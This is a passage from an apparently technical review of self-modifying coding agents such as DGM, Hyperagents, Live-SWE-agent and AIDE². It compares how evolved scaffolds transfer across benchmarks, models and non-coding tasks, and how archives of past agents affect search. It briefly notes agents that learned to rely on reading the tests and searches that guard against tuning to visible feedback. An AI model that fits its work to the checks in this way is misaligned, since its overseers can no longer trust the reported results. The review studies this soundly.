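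For a harder test, Liu and colleagues took agents evolved on Polyglot and ran them on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers repositories in nine languages. They also took agents evolved on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6 and replaced that model with two from DeepSeek. The table gives both sets of results.

| Change | Tested on | Base agent | HGM | MGM | MGM's gain in points | Standard error of gain |
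|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| Model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Model: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 | 8.5 |

MGM's agent solved six more tasks than the base agent on SWE-bench Pro and eight more on SWE-bench Multilingual. Neither gain is convincing alone, but the combined gain is about two standard errors above zero. HGM's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot, yet it solved two fewer tasks than the base agent on SWE-bench Pro and only one more on SWE-bench Multilingual. A large gain on one coding benchmark can therefore fail to carry over to others at all, even when the model stays the same.

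MGM's 42-point gain on Polyglot shrank to an average of about 12 points. The benchmarks differ too much in difficulty for an exact comparison, but some loss is plausible because the agent had learned to rely on reading the tests closely, and in repository tasks the deciding tests are hidden. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, since Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT pick the 60 tasks for each benchmark, and a quarter of those from SWE-bench Pro come from a single project, Tutanota.

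Where an agent stores what it has learned may also affect transfer. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and then moved unchanged to SWE-bench Verified. The evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original only on the three smallest repositories, where a few tasks can change the result. Two rival methods that put lessons from the terminal tasks into the prompt solved fewer SWE-bench tasks overall than the original scaffold and used 11% to 29% more tokens. The proposed explanation is that the model has to read this text at every step, even when it is no longer relevant. An unneeded tool adds much less overhead because the model can ignore it.

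*Evo²* tested transfer in all six directions between three coding benchmarks. The agent evolved on LiveCodeBench scored 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified, about five points below the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified itself and two points above HGM's agent. This suggests that evolution on short, self-contained problems can produce an agent that works well on repositories, despite the failure of DGM's Polyglot agent. It doesn't show how much of the 43.0% came from evolution, because that would require comparison with the starting scaffold's score.

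All these comparisons depend on how good the base agent is. Any competent scaffold would beat DGM's minimal base agent on several benchmarks and with several models, whether or not it came from self-modification. *TransHarness* (2026) similarly objects that existing methods have improved minimal starting systems, while practical use requires gains for strong models in mature scaffolds. It cites a test on held-out tasks in which a simple scaffold, after evolution, still did worse than the established coding agent OpenCode with the same model. Transfer from a weak base agent may therefore mean only that the search found features that every good scaffold already has.

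### From one model to another

A scaffold can fit both a benchmark's tasks and the behaviour of the model it uses. Zhang and colleagues tested for the latter by changing the model in their finished agents. They ran the SWE-bench agents on the same 200 tasks as before and the Polyglot agents on all 225 Polyglot tasks.

| Evolved on | Model | Base agent | Best DGM agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
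| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench agent gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude model used in its evolution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model in the base agent, which suggests that the crude scaffold limited both models and that the stronger one could make more use of a better scaffold. With o3-mini, the gain was only a third as large as with the older Claude model, and a little over two standard errors from zero.

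The Polyglot agent gained only about three tasks out of 225 with either Claude model. That is about 1.3 points, far less than the standard error of more than four points. Zhang and colleagues report these figures in an appendix but still conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support that conclusion, but the Polyglot results count against it.

A likely explanation is that the Polyglot run mainly repaired difficulties that o3-mini had with the base scaffold. The best agent brought o3-mini to 30.7%, close to the 32.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached without any evolution. If Claude never had those difficulties, the evolved scaffold had little to repair. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* supports this general view, describing an evolved scaffold as a layer that compensates for gaps in the model's behaviour and for the practical demands of a language. Such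 a layer should help another model only to the extent that the two models share the same gaps.

MGM's agents transferred better to other models. The scaffold evolved with Qwen3.6 gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Verified with that model, 16.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 30.0 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 30.0-point gain is about three and a half standard errors from zero, which makes it much more certain than the gain with Qwen3.6. HGM's agent also transferred well, gaining 10.0 and 25.0 points, although HGM's Polyglot agent had failed on new benchmarks.

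Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with extended reasoning on and the DeepSeek models with it off, which may have inflated these gains. This difference may also explain why the small Qwen model scored 68.3% in the base scaffold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 45.0%. The evolved scaffold's debugging routine may replace some of the missing reasoning. With reasoning on, the DeepSeek models would probably start higher and gain less.

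On the full Polyglot set, MGM's Polyglot agent reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the highest score in these transfer experiments. The result is also one of the least informative, because Liu and colleagues do not give the base agent's score with the same model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that HGM's evolved agent, when switched to GPT-5, solved 57.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, and matched the best hand-designed agent, but it too gives no score for the base agent with the same model.

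Most of these experiments changed the model but kept the tasks used to select agents. A new model produces fresh attempts, so a gain that persists can't be due only to lucky outputs during the search. It could still come from tuning to those tasks. For example, MGM's tool for tracing "autodoc" failures should help any model with the Sphinx tasks in the set. The strongest test would change both the model and the tasks, as when DGM's SWE-bench agent was tested on Polyglot with o3-mini.

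### Changing the agent during each task

Evolved scaffolds transfer unevenly, which is an argument for not fixing the scaffold in advance. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, let the agent adapt while it works on a task. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines in which the model can only run shell commands. They changed the opening prompt to explain how to write tools, and they added a short message after every step that prompts the model to consider whether a new or revised tool would help.

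A tool here is a script that the model writes to disk and then runs like any other command. The model wrote one editor that prints a warning if the text to be replaced is not in the file. The standard command `sed` reports success even then, so a model can wrongly treat the edit as made. For a task involving MARC files, a format for library records, the model wrote a script to display them in readable form. The prompt explicitly allows tools that are not general, whereas DGM's instructions rule out fixes for a particular repository.

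In principle the agent could rewrite any part of its scaffold, but in these experiments it made tools almost exclusively and left the main loop unchanged. It also discards its tools after each task, so there are no selection tasks to overfit and no evolved agent that has to transfer. Generalisation depends instead on the model's ability to make useful tools when prompted.

Xia and colleagues tested this with four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

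| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task before | Cost per task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The gains are modest, and each is between one and two standard errors, but all four models improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In a smaller experiment on 50 of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose 14 points, from 62% to 76%, almost three times its gain on the full set. Without the reminder after each step, it scored 64%, so nearly all of that gain seems to depend on the reminder, although the difference between 64% and 76% is only six tasks.

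The method can also lower scores. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-nano fell from 44% to 14%. It failed to understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5-mini, another small model, solved one fewer task. A scaffold that requires the model to build its own tools therefore suits strong models, whereas a finished scaffold can give a weak model tools it could not have written.

The evidence from other benchmarks is thinner. Live-SWE-agent solved 23 of 50 tasks (46%) from SWE-bench Multilingual, three more than mini-SWE-agent. On 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, it scored 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, a hand-designed scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines. The difference is less than one standard error, but Live-SWE-agent notably matched SWE-agent with a much smaller scaffold.

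Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with three systems that evolve an agent in advance. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent scored 65.0%, compared with 56.7% for HGM's agent, 53.3% for DGM's and 50.0% for SICA's. DGM's search took 1,231 hours and HGM's took 512, while Live-SWE-agent needed no search. Its lead over HGM is five tasks, a little under one standard error. The other three scores come from earlier work, and those systems started from different scaffolds. Without a score for plain mini-SWE-agent on the same 60 tasks, it is impossible to tell how much of the lead comes from making tools. GPT-5-mini solved 59.8% of the full benchmark with plain mini-SWE-agent, so tool-making may have contributed little.

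The cost comparison is more persuasive. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, tool-making added about 12 cents per task. One DGM run cost $22,000, which would pay for tool-making on more than 180,000 tasks. Evolving a scaffold in advance makes sense if the result is clearly better, or if a cheap model can use a scaffold that it could not have made.

The two approaches are compatible. Liu and colleagues suggest first evolving a robust base agent and then letting it adapt to each task. Xia and colleagues propose that an agent could save its useful tools and load them for later tasks. The agent would then need a way to decide which tools to keep, and a tool that helped with one library's records might be useless or distracting in the next repository.

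## Transfer to tasks outside software engineering

The agents described so far wrote or repaired software, where a precise editing tool or a closer reading of the tests helps directly. Researchers have also tried self-modification on other kinds of tasks. In some, the agent still writes a program, such as a script that trains a machine-learning model or a function that teaches a simulated robot to walk, and the score comes from running it. In others, the agent gives an answer or a judgement, such as whether a conference should accept a paper, and the score is its agreement with a known label. Coding skill should carry over to the tasks that involve writing a program, but there is less reason to expect it to improve judgement.

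Researchers can test an evolved agent unchanged in a new domain, or run the whole search again on tasks from that domain. A successful new search shows that the method works in that domain, but not that anything an agent learned from code is useful there. Nearly all the positive results on judgement tasks come from new searches.

### An agent that can edit its own improver

In DGM, the model that diagnoses failed tasks uses a fixed prompt that asks for improvements to coding ability. If the tasks are paper reviews, this prompt leads to better coding tools but not better reviews. DGM also assumes that an agent with a higher score is better at modifying itself. But Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that getting better at writing poetry does not necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code.

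In March 2026, researchers at Meta and several universities published a solution, revised in November, that puts the task agent and the meta agent into one editable program, a "hyperagent". At the start, the task agent makes a single model call and returns the response. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and it is given the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left. A one-sentence instruction tells it to modify any part of the codebase. It can therefore rewrite the task agent's prompts and control flow, and its own procedure for making later modifications. The model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. As in DGM, an archive stores the agents.

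Zhang and colleagues ran this system, DGM-Hyperagents, on paper review and robot reward design together, for 100 iterations. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depended on its average score across the two domains. They compared the system with the original DGM and a version whose diagnosis prompt they had adapted by hand to the new domains. They ran each method five times. The table gives the median score on held-out tasks, with the 95% interval in brackets.

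| Agent | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| Hand-built baseline | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws five runs at random with replacement and takes the median of each draw. With only five runs, such an interval extends from the worst run to the best, because the worst run is the median in about 6% of draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. So at least one run of the original DGM reached 51% on paper review, and the worst hyperagent run did no better than the median run of the hand-adapted DGM.

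DGM-Hyperagents significantly outperformed the original DGM in both domains. Its lead over the hand-adapted version was not significant in either, but five runs give the test very little power. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on pairs. If each run supplies one pair, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the result loses significance if even one pair favours the other method. The results therefore support only the claim that an editable meta agent can replace adapting DGM to a new domain by hand, and leave open whether it does better than a person's adaptation.

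### Judging papers, grading proofs and answering exam questions

In the paper-review domain, the agent receives the full text of a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. The papers come from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4o makes the predictions. Zhang and colleagues used 100 papers for feedback during the search, another 100 to score potential parents, and a final 100 for the held-out test.

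The initial agent scored 0.0 on these accept-or-reject decisions because it did not tell the model to answer in the form the scorer required or extract a decision from the response, so every answer counted as wrong. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so the score can't be explained by poor judgement. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the interface. The best agent's code is consistent with this, since an early edit adds an instruction that the response must be exactly "accept" or "reject", in lower case.

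Learning the format probably accounts for about 50 of the 71 points. It also explains much of the gap between the hyperagents and the original DGM, whose median run never produced usable answers. The DGM run that scored 51% may have learned the format and then done no better than chance. Comparing the hyperagents' score with 50%, or with the hand-built reviewer's 63%, is a fairer measure of what they learned about reviewing.

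Some of that gap reflects better judgement of papers. In one run, the agent from iteration 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right about 52% of them. The agent from iteration 55 accepted 25% and was right about 63%, because it identified 88% of the rejected papers and 38% of the accepted ones. These figures imply that the conferences had accepted half of the papers in the set, so an agent that rejected more papers at random would still be right half the time. The stricter prompt must therefore have helped the model tell strong papers from weak ones. The best agent's prompt contains seven criteria for acceptance, a list of grounds for rejection, and a rule to reject when in doubt.

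The lead over the hand-built reviewer is less secure. The eight-point gap on 100 papers is only 1.2 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and the worst of the five runs fell below the baseline. The comparison also favours the hyperagents, because their search could use 200 labelled papers of the kind used in the test. The baseline reviewer comes from AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, and was built to help improve those papers. Zhang and colleagues note that the score measures agreement with past decisions, not review quality, and that the model may have memorised some of the published decisions. Holding the test papers out of the search does not prevent such memorisation.

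The other judgement domain is grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems from the IMO-GradingBench benchmark. The agent receives the problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A grade is correct only if it matches the expert's exactly. The initial agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format. After 200 iterations, the median score on 100 held-out gradings was 0.610, with a range from 0.510 to 0.680. ProofAutoGrader, which the benchmark's creators built by hand, scored 0.670.

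To improve on ProofAutoGrader, Zhang and colleagues had to use it as the starting task agent, together with a meta agent from an earlier run. After 200 iterations, the best grader's accuracy was 0.700, three more correct grades out of 100 than ProofAutoGrader. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, but this set is not entirely held out because it includes the gradings used during the search. The evolved grader was better at recognising partial credit. It identified 43 "almost correct" solutions and 72 partial solutions, while ProofAutoGrader identified 13 and 47. But it recognised fewer fully correct solutions, and the average size of its errors hardly changed (from 0.178 to 0.175).

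These gains all come from searches within the domain. Zhang and colleagues also took agents evolved on paper review and reward design and tested them on grading without further changes, and all five scored 0.0. The published code of the best paper-review agent may explain this. The agent uses its reviewing criteria only when the domain is named "paper_review" and gives other domains a generic prompt, so those criteria cannot transfer to another kind of judgement. The meta agents may still have learned something general about how to improve a task agent, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately with a measure called imp@50.

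Another group, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), has since rerun HyperAgents as the baseline in *Predict Before You Modify*, which adds a component that forecasts the effect of a code change before evaluation. They used the same four domains (Polyglot, paper review, reward design and grading), with five runs of 40 generations each. On 100 held-out gradings, their best variant scored eight points higher than HyperAgents. They scored paper review only on the validation papers that also guided selection, and reward design only on the training task, so their work adds no held-out evidence for either.

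Xie and colleagues' coding result is a reason for caution about how reliably HyperAgents improves. In their experiment, it gained a median of 5.4 points, or nine tasks, on 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, compared with roughly 18 points on unseen tasks in the earlier experiment. The figures are not directly comparable because Xie and colleagues used a different model for the modifications and ran half as many iterations. In their median run, only two of the 40 new agents did well enough on the first ten tasks to go on to the full set.

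The remaining evidence on non-code answers is negative. Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA separately on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The base agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could pass questions to a sub-agent that ran o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Together they averaged 76% on the two benchmarks. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond, an average of 83%. The scaffold appears to have lowered the average by about seven points before the search began.

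SICA then added several components, including a symbolic calculator, a verifier and a geometry specialist, but scores improved little even though these were the tasks used for selection. That left little gain that could generalise. In many attempts, the main agent simply passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions interrupted the model's chain of reasoning. When the model is already good at such questions, the best scaffold may be one that interferes little with its reasoning.

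### Reward functions for a simulated robot

Reward design is closer to ordinary programming. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a robot points for what it does at each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to earn more points. The agent reads a description of the desired behaviour and writes the reward function in Python. Zhang and colleagues then use the function to train a four-legged robot in a physics simulator and score the trained robot's behaviour.

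During the search, the robot had to walk forward at a given speed. In the held-out test, it had to raise its torso as high as possible, which required a new reward function. This split is harder than the one between two random sets of papers, but the evidence covers only one robot and one test task, repeated six times.

The initial agent scored 0.060, mostly because its functions used variables that do not exist in the simulator or produced controllers that did not work. As with paper review, part of the improvement came from learning the interface. The best agent's prompt lists the available variables and forbids any others. That list is useful for any behaviour of the same robot, including jumping, but the prompt's advice on tracking forward speed is specific to walking.

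The hand-built baseline, which scored 0.348, is weak. It rewards the height of the torso directly, which takes one line of code and produces a robot that stands as tall as it can. The hand-adapted DGM had the same median score, and its agents often got stuck on this solution. The hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that made the robot jump. The robot must crouch before it jumps, so the function has to encourage a movement that briefly lowers the torso. Their median score of 0.372 is only 7% above the baseline, but even the worst of their five runs beat it.

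### Agents that do machine-learning research

Weco AI, which develops research agents, provides a larger body of evidence on executed code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², which evolves an agent that improves other programs. This agent receives a working program and a metric, such as a training script and the accuracy of the model it trains. It tries one edit after another and submits the version it selects as best.

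AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task and sees a public score for each version of the program. It stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the model and running the programs, and then submits one solution. The outer loop scores this solution on private data that the agent has not seen. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the selection tasks.

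In the outer loop, a second agent, called the meta agent, reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. AIDE² keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher. The selection tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and the design of scaffolds for language models.

Every research agent has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot win simply by using more resources, as DGM's best agent could when it made three attempts at each task. The private scores guard against agents that tune their solutions to the feedback they see. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had a higher public score than the best agent at the time, so selection by public score could have accepted them. However, the outer loop selects rewrites by their private scores, and with dozens of rewrites scored on the same tasks, the winner's score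 is likely to be somewhat too high.

In the main run, which took eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, an average of 0.011 per accepted rewrite. In two further runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the accepted rewrites may have scored higher by chance.

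The meta agent in this run was Weco's production agent, which the company had developed over two years. The run was therefore not strictly self-modification, although the production agent and the agent it modified use the same kind of tree search. Srikanth and colleagues later used an evolved agent to run the outer loop, but the results were inconclusive. The production agent also served as the comparison, scoring 0.749 on the selection tasks, below the final evolved agent.

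Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 of the main run on four benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. FML-Bench tasks involve improving research code in areas such as privacy and continual learning. The task based on WeatherBench 2 is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. The table gives average scores with standard errors. Each benchmark has its own scale, and higher scores are better on all four.

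| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 | 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 | 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 18 | 3 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

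The final agent clearly improved on the agent it started from, by about seven standard errors on ALE-Bench and about three and a half on both MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. On the weather task, three runs are too few for a standard error to mean much, but the results suggest an improvement there too. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerics in all three of their runs, while the starting agent and Weco's own agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

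The lead over Weco's own agent is much less general. The two agents are level on FML-Bench and differ by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The large lead is on ALE-Bench, where Weco's agent did slightly worse than the simple agent the search started from, so it was evidently not a strong baseline for that kind of problem. The best evidence of its strength is from FML-Bench, where it scored above six other research agents, including the original AIDE, although the margins between the leaders were small. Starting from a simple agent, an eight-day search produced one at least as good as Weco's, but the evidence that it is better comes mainly from one set of ten problems and a single weather task.

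Some of the improvement came from repairing an obvious weakness, as it did in DGM. The starting agent copied its whole history into each prompt for a new draft or improvement. In five of its 54 runs on FML-Bench, the prompt became too long for the model and the run ended early. The final agent used a short summary instead, and its prompts late in a run were 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts also allow more attempts under a fixed dollar budget. Extra attempts can't explain the gain on FML-Bench, though, because Srikanth and colleagues limited the number of steps there instead of the cost.

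The search policy changed too. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have worked well. Every five steps it also takes the best solution and continues it under a different strategy. These changes aren't specific to machine learning, which makes the transfer to weather modelling easier to understand. The final agent also has a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed the choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs.

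Only the weather task falls outside the broad families of tasks used to select the agents. ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench all belong to those families. All four also present the work in the same form, a program to edit and a score to raise, so the agents had no new interface to learn. Together, the 51 tasks provide much more held-out evidence on executed code than the robot experiment does. But the evolved agents all come from one run, and Srikanth and colleagues do not report external results for the other two.

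The gains persisted when the model changed. The search used Gemini 3 Flash for all its research agents, while the FML-Bench tests used GPT-5.4 and the weather task used Gemini 3.1 Pro. In both cases the tasks and the model were new, which is a stronger test than most coding agents have faced. Srikanth and colleagues also compared the starting and final agents on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench, using three models and a larger budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 with Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5. Overlong prompts cut short 48 of the starting agent's runs, so this old weakness accounts for some of the difference. On MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 was the strongest of the three models, the evolved scaffold made no measurable difference to its score.

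## Experiments on keeping an archive of past agents

AIDE² modifies only its best agent so far. DGM and DGM-Hyperagents keep nearly every agent that works and can return to any of them, even one with a poor score. Zhang and colleagues regard this archive as essential to their results. Their experiments show that it lets a search recover from bad edits, but there is much weaker evidence that low-scoring agents lead to better ones.

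### The idea of stepping stones

The case for an archive comes from research on evolutionary algorithms. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze with a dead end close to the exit. If the search keeps the robots that finish nearest the exit, it gets stuck at the dead end, because the route out first leads away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up somewhere new.

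MAP-Elites, a method by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, searches for solutions that are both good and varied, an approach known as quality-diversity. It sorts solutions into a grid by features such as a robot's height and weight, and keeps the best one in each cell. A tall, slow robot can therefore stay in the grid even if a short one is faster, and its descendants may be faster than both. A weaker solution that leads to a better one is called a stepping stone.

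A coding agent could also need stepping stones. For example, an edit might make the file editor reject a replacement if the old text occurs more than once in the file. The score might fall at first because the model keeps submitting fragments that are too short, and recover only when a second edit adds an instruction to include more context. A search that keeps only improvements would discard the first edit and might never reach the second.

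### What DGM stores and how it picks a parent

DGM has no measure of how solutions differ, which novelty search and MAP-Elites both need. Zhang and colleagues describe the principle as keeping an agent if it is "interestingly new", but their algorithm checks only that the agent runs and can still edit code, so two nearly identical agents count as separate candidates.

DGM picks an agent as the next parent with a probability equal to the agent's weight divided by the total weight of the archive. The weight is the product of a factor that rises with the agent's score, along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 0.5, and a factor that shrinks with each working child the agent has. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary archive of three agents.

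| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Child factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 26% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.269 | 70% |
| Base agent | 20% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.016 | 4% |

If agent A scores ten points higher than agent B and neither has children, A is almost twice as likely to become the parent. If A has one child and B has none, A loses that advantage. DGM therefore spreads its attempts widely over agents with similar scores, which is sensible because a ten-point difference on 60 tasks can be luck. It seldom returns to very weak agents, although it always has some chance of choosing them. In practice, most of the stepping stones it can use are agents that score somewhat below the best.

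Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends only on how many of an agent's children can still edit code. A parent that produces only broken agents therefore keeps its full weight, and in DGM's SWE-bench run nearly half of all new agents were broken.

DGM-Hyperagents uses almost the same rule, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the average of the three highest scores in the archive. As scores improve, the search therefore selects older agents less often. Once the best agents score 70%, an agent at 40% has about a tenth of their weight if none of them has children, compared with almost a third under DGM's original rule.

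### Runs without an archive

To test the archive, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of DGM that keeps only the newest agent able to edit code and always modifies it. Its best agent scored 23.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the base agent and 50.0% for the full system. On the Polyglot subset it scored 14.0%, the same as the base agent, while the full system scored 38.0%. Only 32.5% of the agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 51.3% with the archive.

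The same test on DGM-Hyperagents gave a similar result over five runs. Without an archive, the median score on held-out tasks was 0.0 for paper review and 0.116 for robot reward design, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system. Zhang and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. The median of zero means that at least three of the five runs never produced a reviewer whose answers the scorer could use. The best run got 56% of the papers right, so a search without an archive can sometimes produce answers in a usable format.

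Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that a search needs an archive of stepping stones. However, a search that always continues from its newest agent both lacks an archive and ignores the scores when it picks a parent. If an edit halves the agent's success rate but leaves it able to edit code, every later agent descends from the damaged one. Someone trying to improve a program would normally keep the best version so far, since saving it takes almost no effort.

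In another experiment in *Hyperagents*, the system kept its archive but picked parents from it at random, so scores again had no influence on what it modified next. The average test score over paper review and reward design rose from 0.030 for the initial agent to a median of 0.428 over five runs. Without an archive, the average of the two tasks' medians was only about 0.06. Keeping old agents therefore helps a lot even when the system doesn't select the good ones, presumably because one bad edit no longer spoils every later agent.

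### Building only on the best agent

Keeping only the best agent also protects a search from bad edits. If stepping stones matter, an archive should beat this rule too. *Hyperagents* does not make this comparison, but the appendix to the DGM paper does. Zhang and colleagues call the version that keeps only the best agent DGM Greedy, and designed it to imitate how SICA chooses a parent.

| Which agent the search modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
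|---|---|---|
| None (base agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the newest | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |

When the search always modifies the newest agent, it scores 27 points lower on SWE-bench and 24 points lower on Polyglot than with the full archive. Keeping the best agent recovers 16.7 of those points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. Stepping stones, meaning weaker agents that later lead to better ones, can account for at most the remaining 10.3 and 8 points.

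If the scores are treated as independent samples of tasks, the SWE-bench scores differ by about one and a half to two standard errors, depending on how many tasks the greedy agent attempted. The Polyglot scores differ by four tasks out of 50, which is less than one standard error. But both searches used the same tasks, so it is better to compare the differences with the variation between runs. All three of DGM's Polyglot runs ended well above the greedy run's 30%. This favours the archive, although Zhang and colleagues report only one score for the greedy version on each benchmark and don't say how much its results vary. They also did not test the greedy agents on held-out tasks, so the archive's advantage may be smaller on new ones.

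Even if the archive's advantage over the greedy version is real, it could come from handling noisy scores better rather than from weaker agents serving as stepping stones to better ones. A greedy search can get stuck on an agent that scored well by luck, modifying it until another agent scores higher. DGM is less likely to choose an agent as a parent the more children it has, so it moves to other agents after a few attempts. This could help even if the truly best agent always made the best parent.

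AIDE² shows that a search can make steady progress without returning to weaker agents. It edited only its current best agent and still found seven improvements in 99 attempts, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Srikanth and colleagues ran each agent several times on each task and averaged the results, which made it less likely that an agent would win by luck. The meta agent could also read all the earlier agents and their grades, so a failed rewrite could still inform the next one. No version of AIDE² had an archive of parents, so nobody knows whether one would have shortened the two gaps of 22 steps between improvements.

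ELITE doesn't use benchmark scores to guide its modifications, but it finished within three points of DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which both used archives and scores. Ren and colleagues point out that a score for a whole agent doesn't show how to combine useful parts of different agents.

### Two dips in the winning lineage

Zhang and colleagues also support the stepping-stone idea with the ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent. Two agents in this line, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants later outscored every earlier agent. A search that modified only its best agent would have abandoned the line at iteration 4.

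This shows that a series of edits can lead to a good agent even if some of them lower the score. The drops may not have been necessary, since another series of edits might have reached the same design without them. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often lower-scoring agents led to better ones. To measure that, they would have to compare the descendants of all the agents that scored below their parents with the descendants of those that scored above.

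The dips may have been noise. On 60 tasks, an agent that is truly five points better than its parent will score lower about a quarter of the time. The published lineage contains six modifications, so one or two apparent dips would be unsurprising even if every edit had been an improvement. In that case, the archive helped by keeping good agents that had scored low by chance, rather than worse agents that served as stepping stones to better ones.

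### Judging an agent by its descendants

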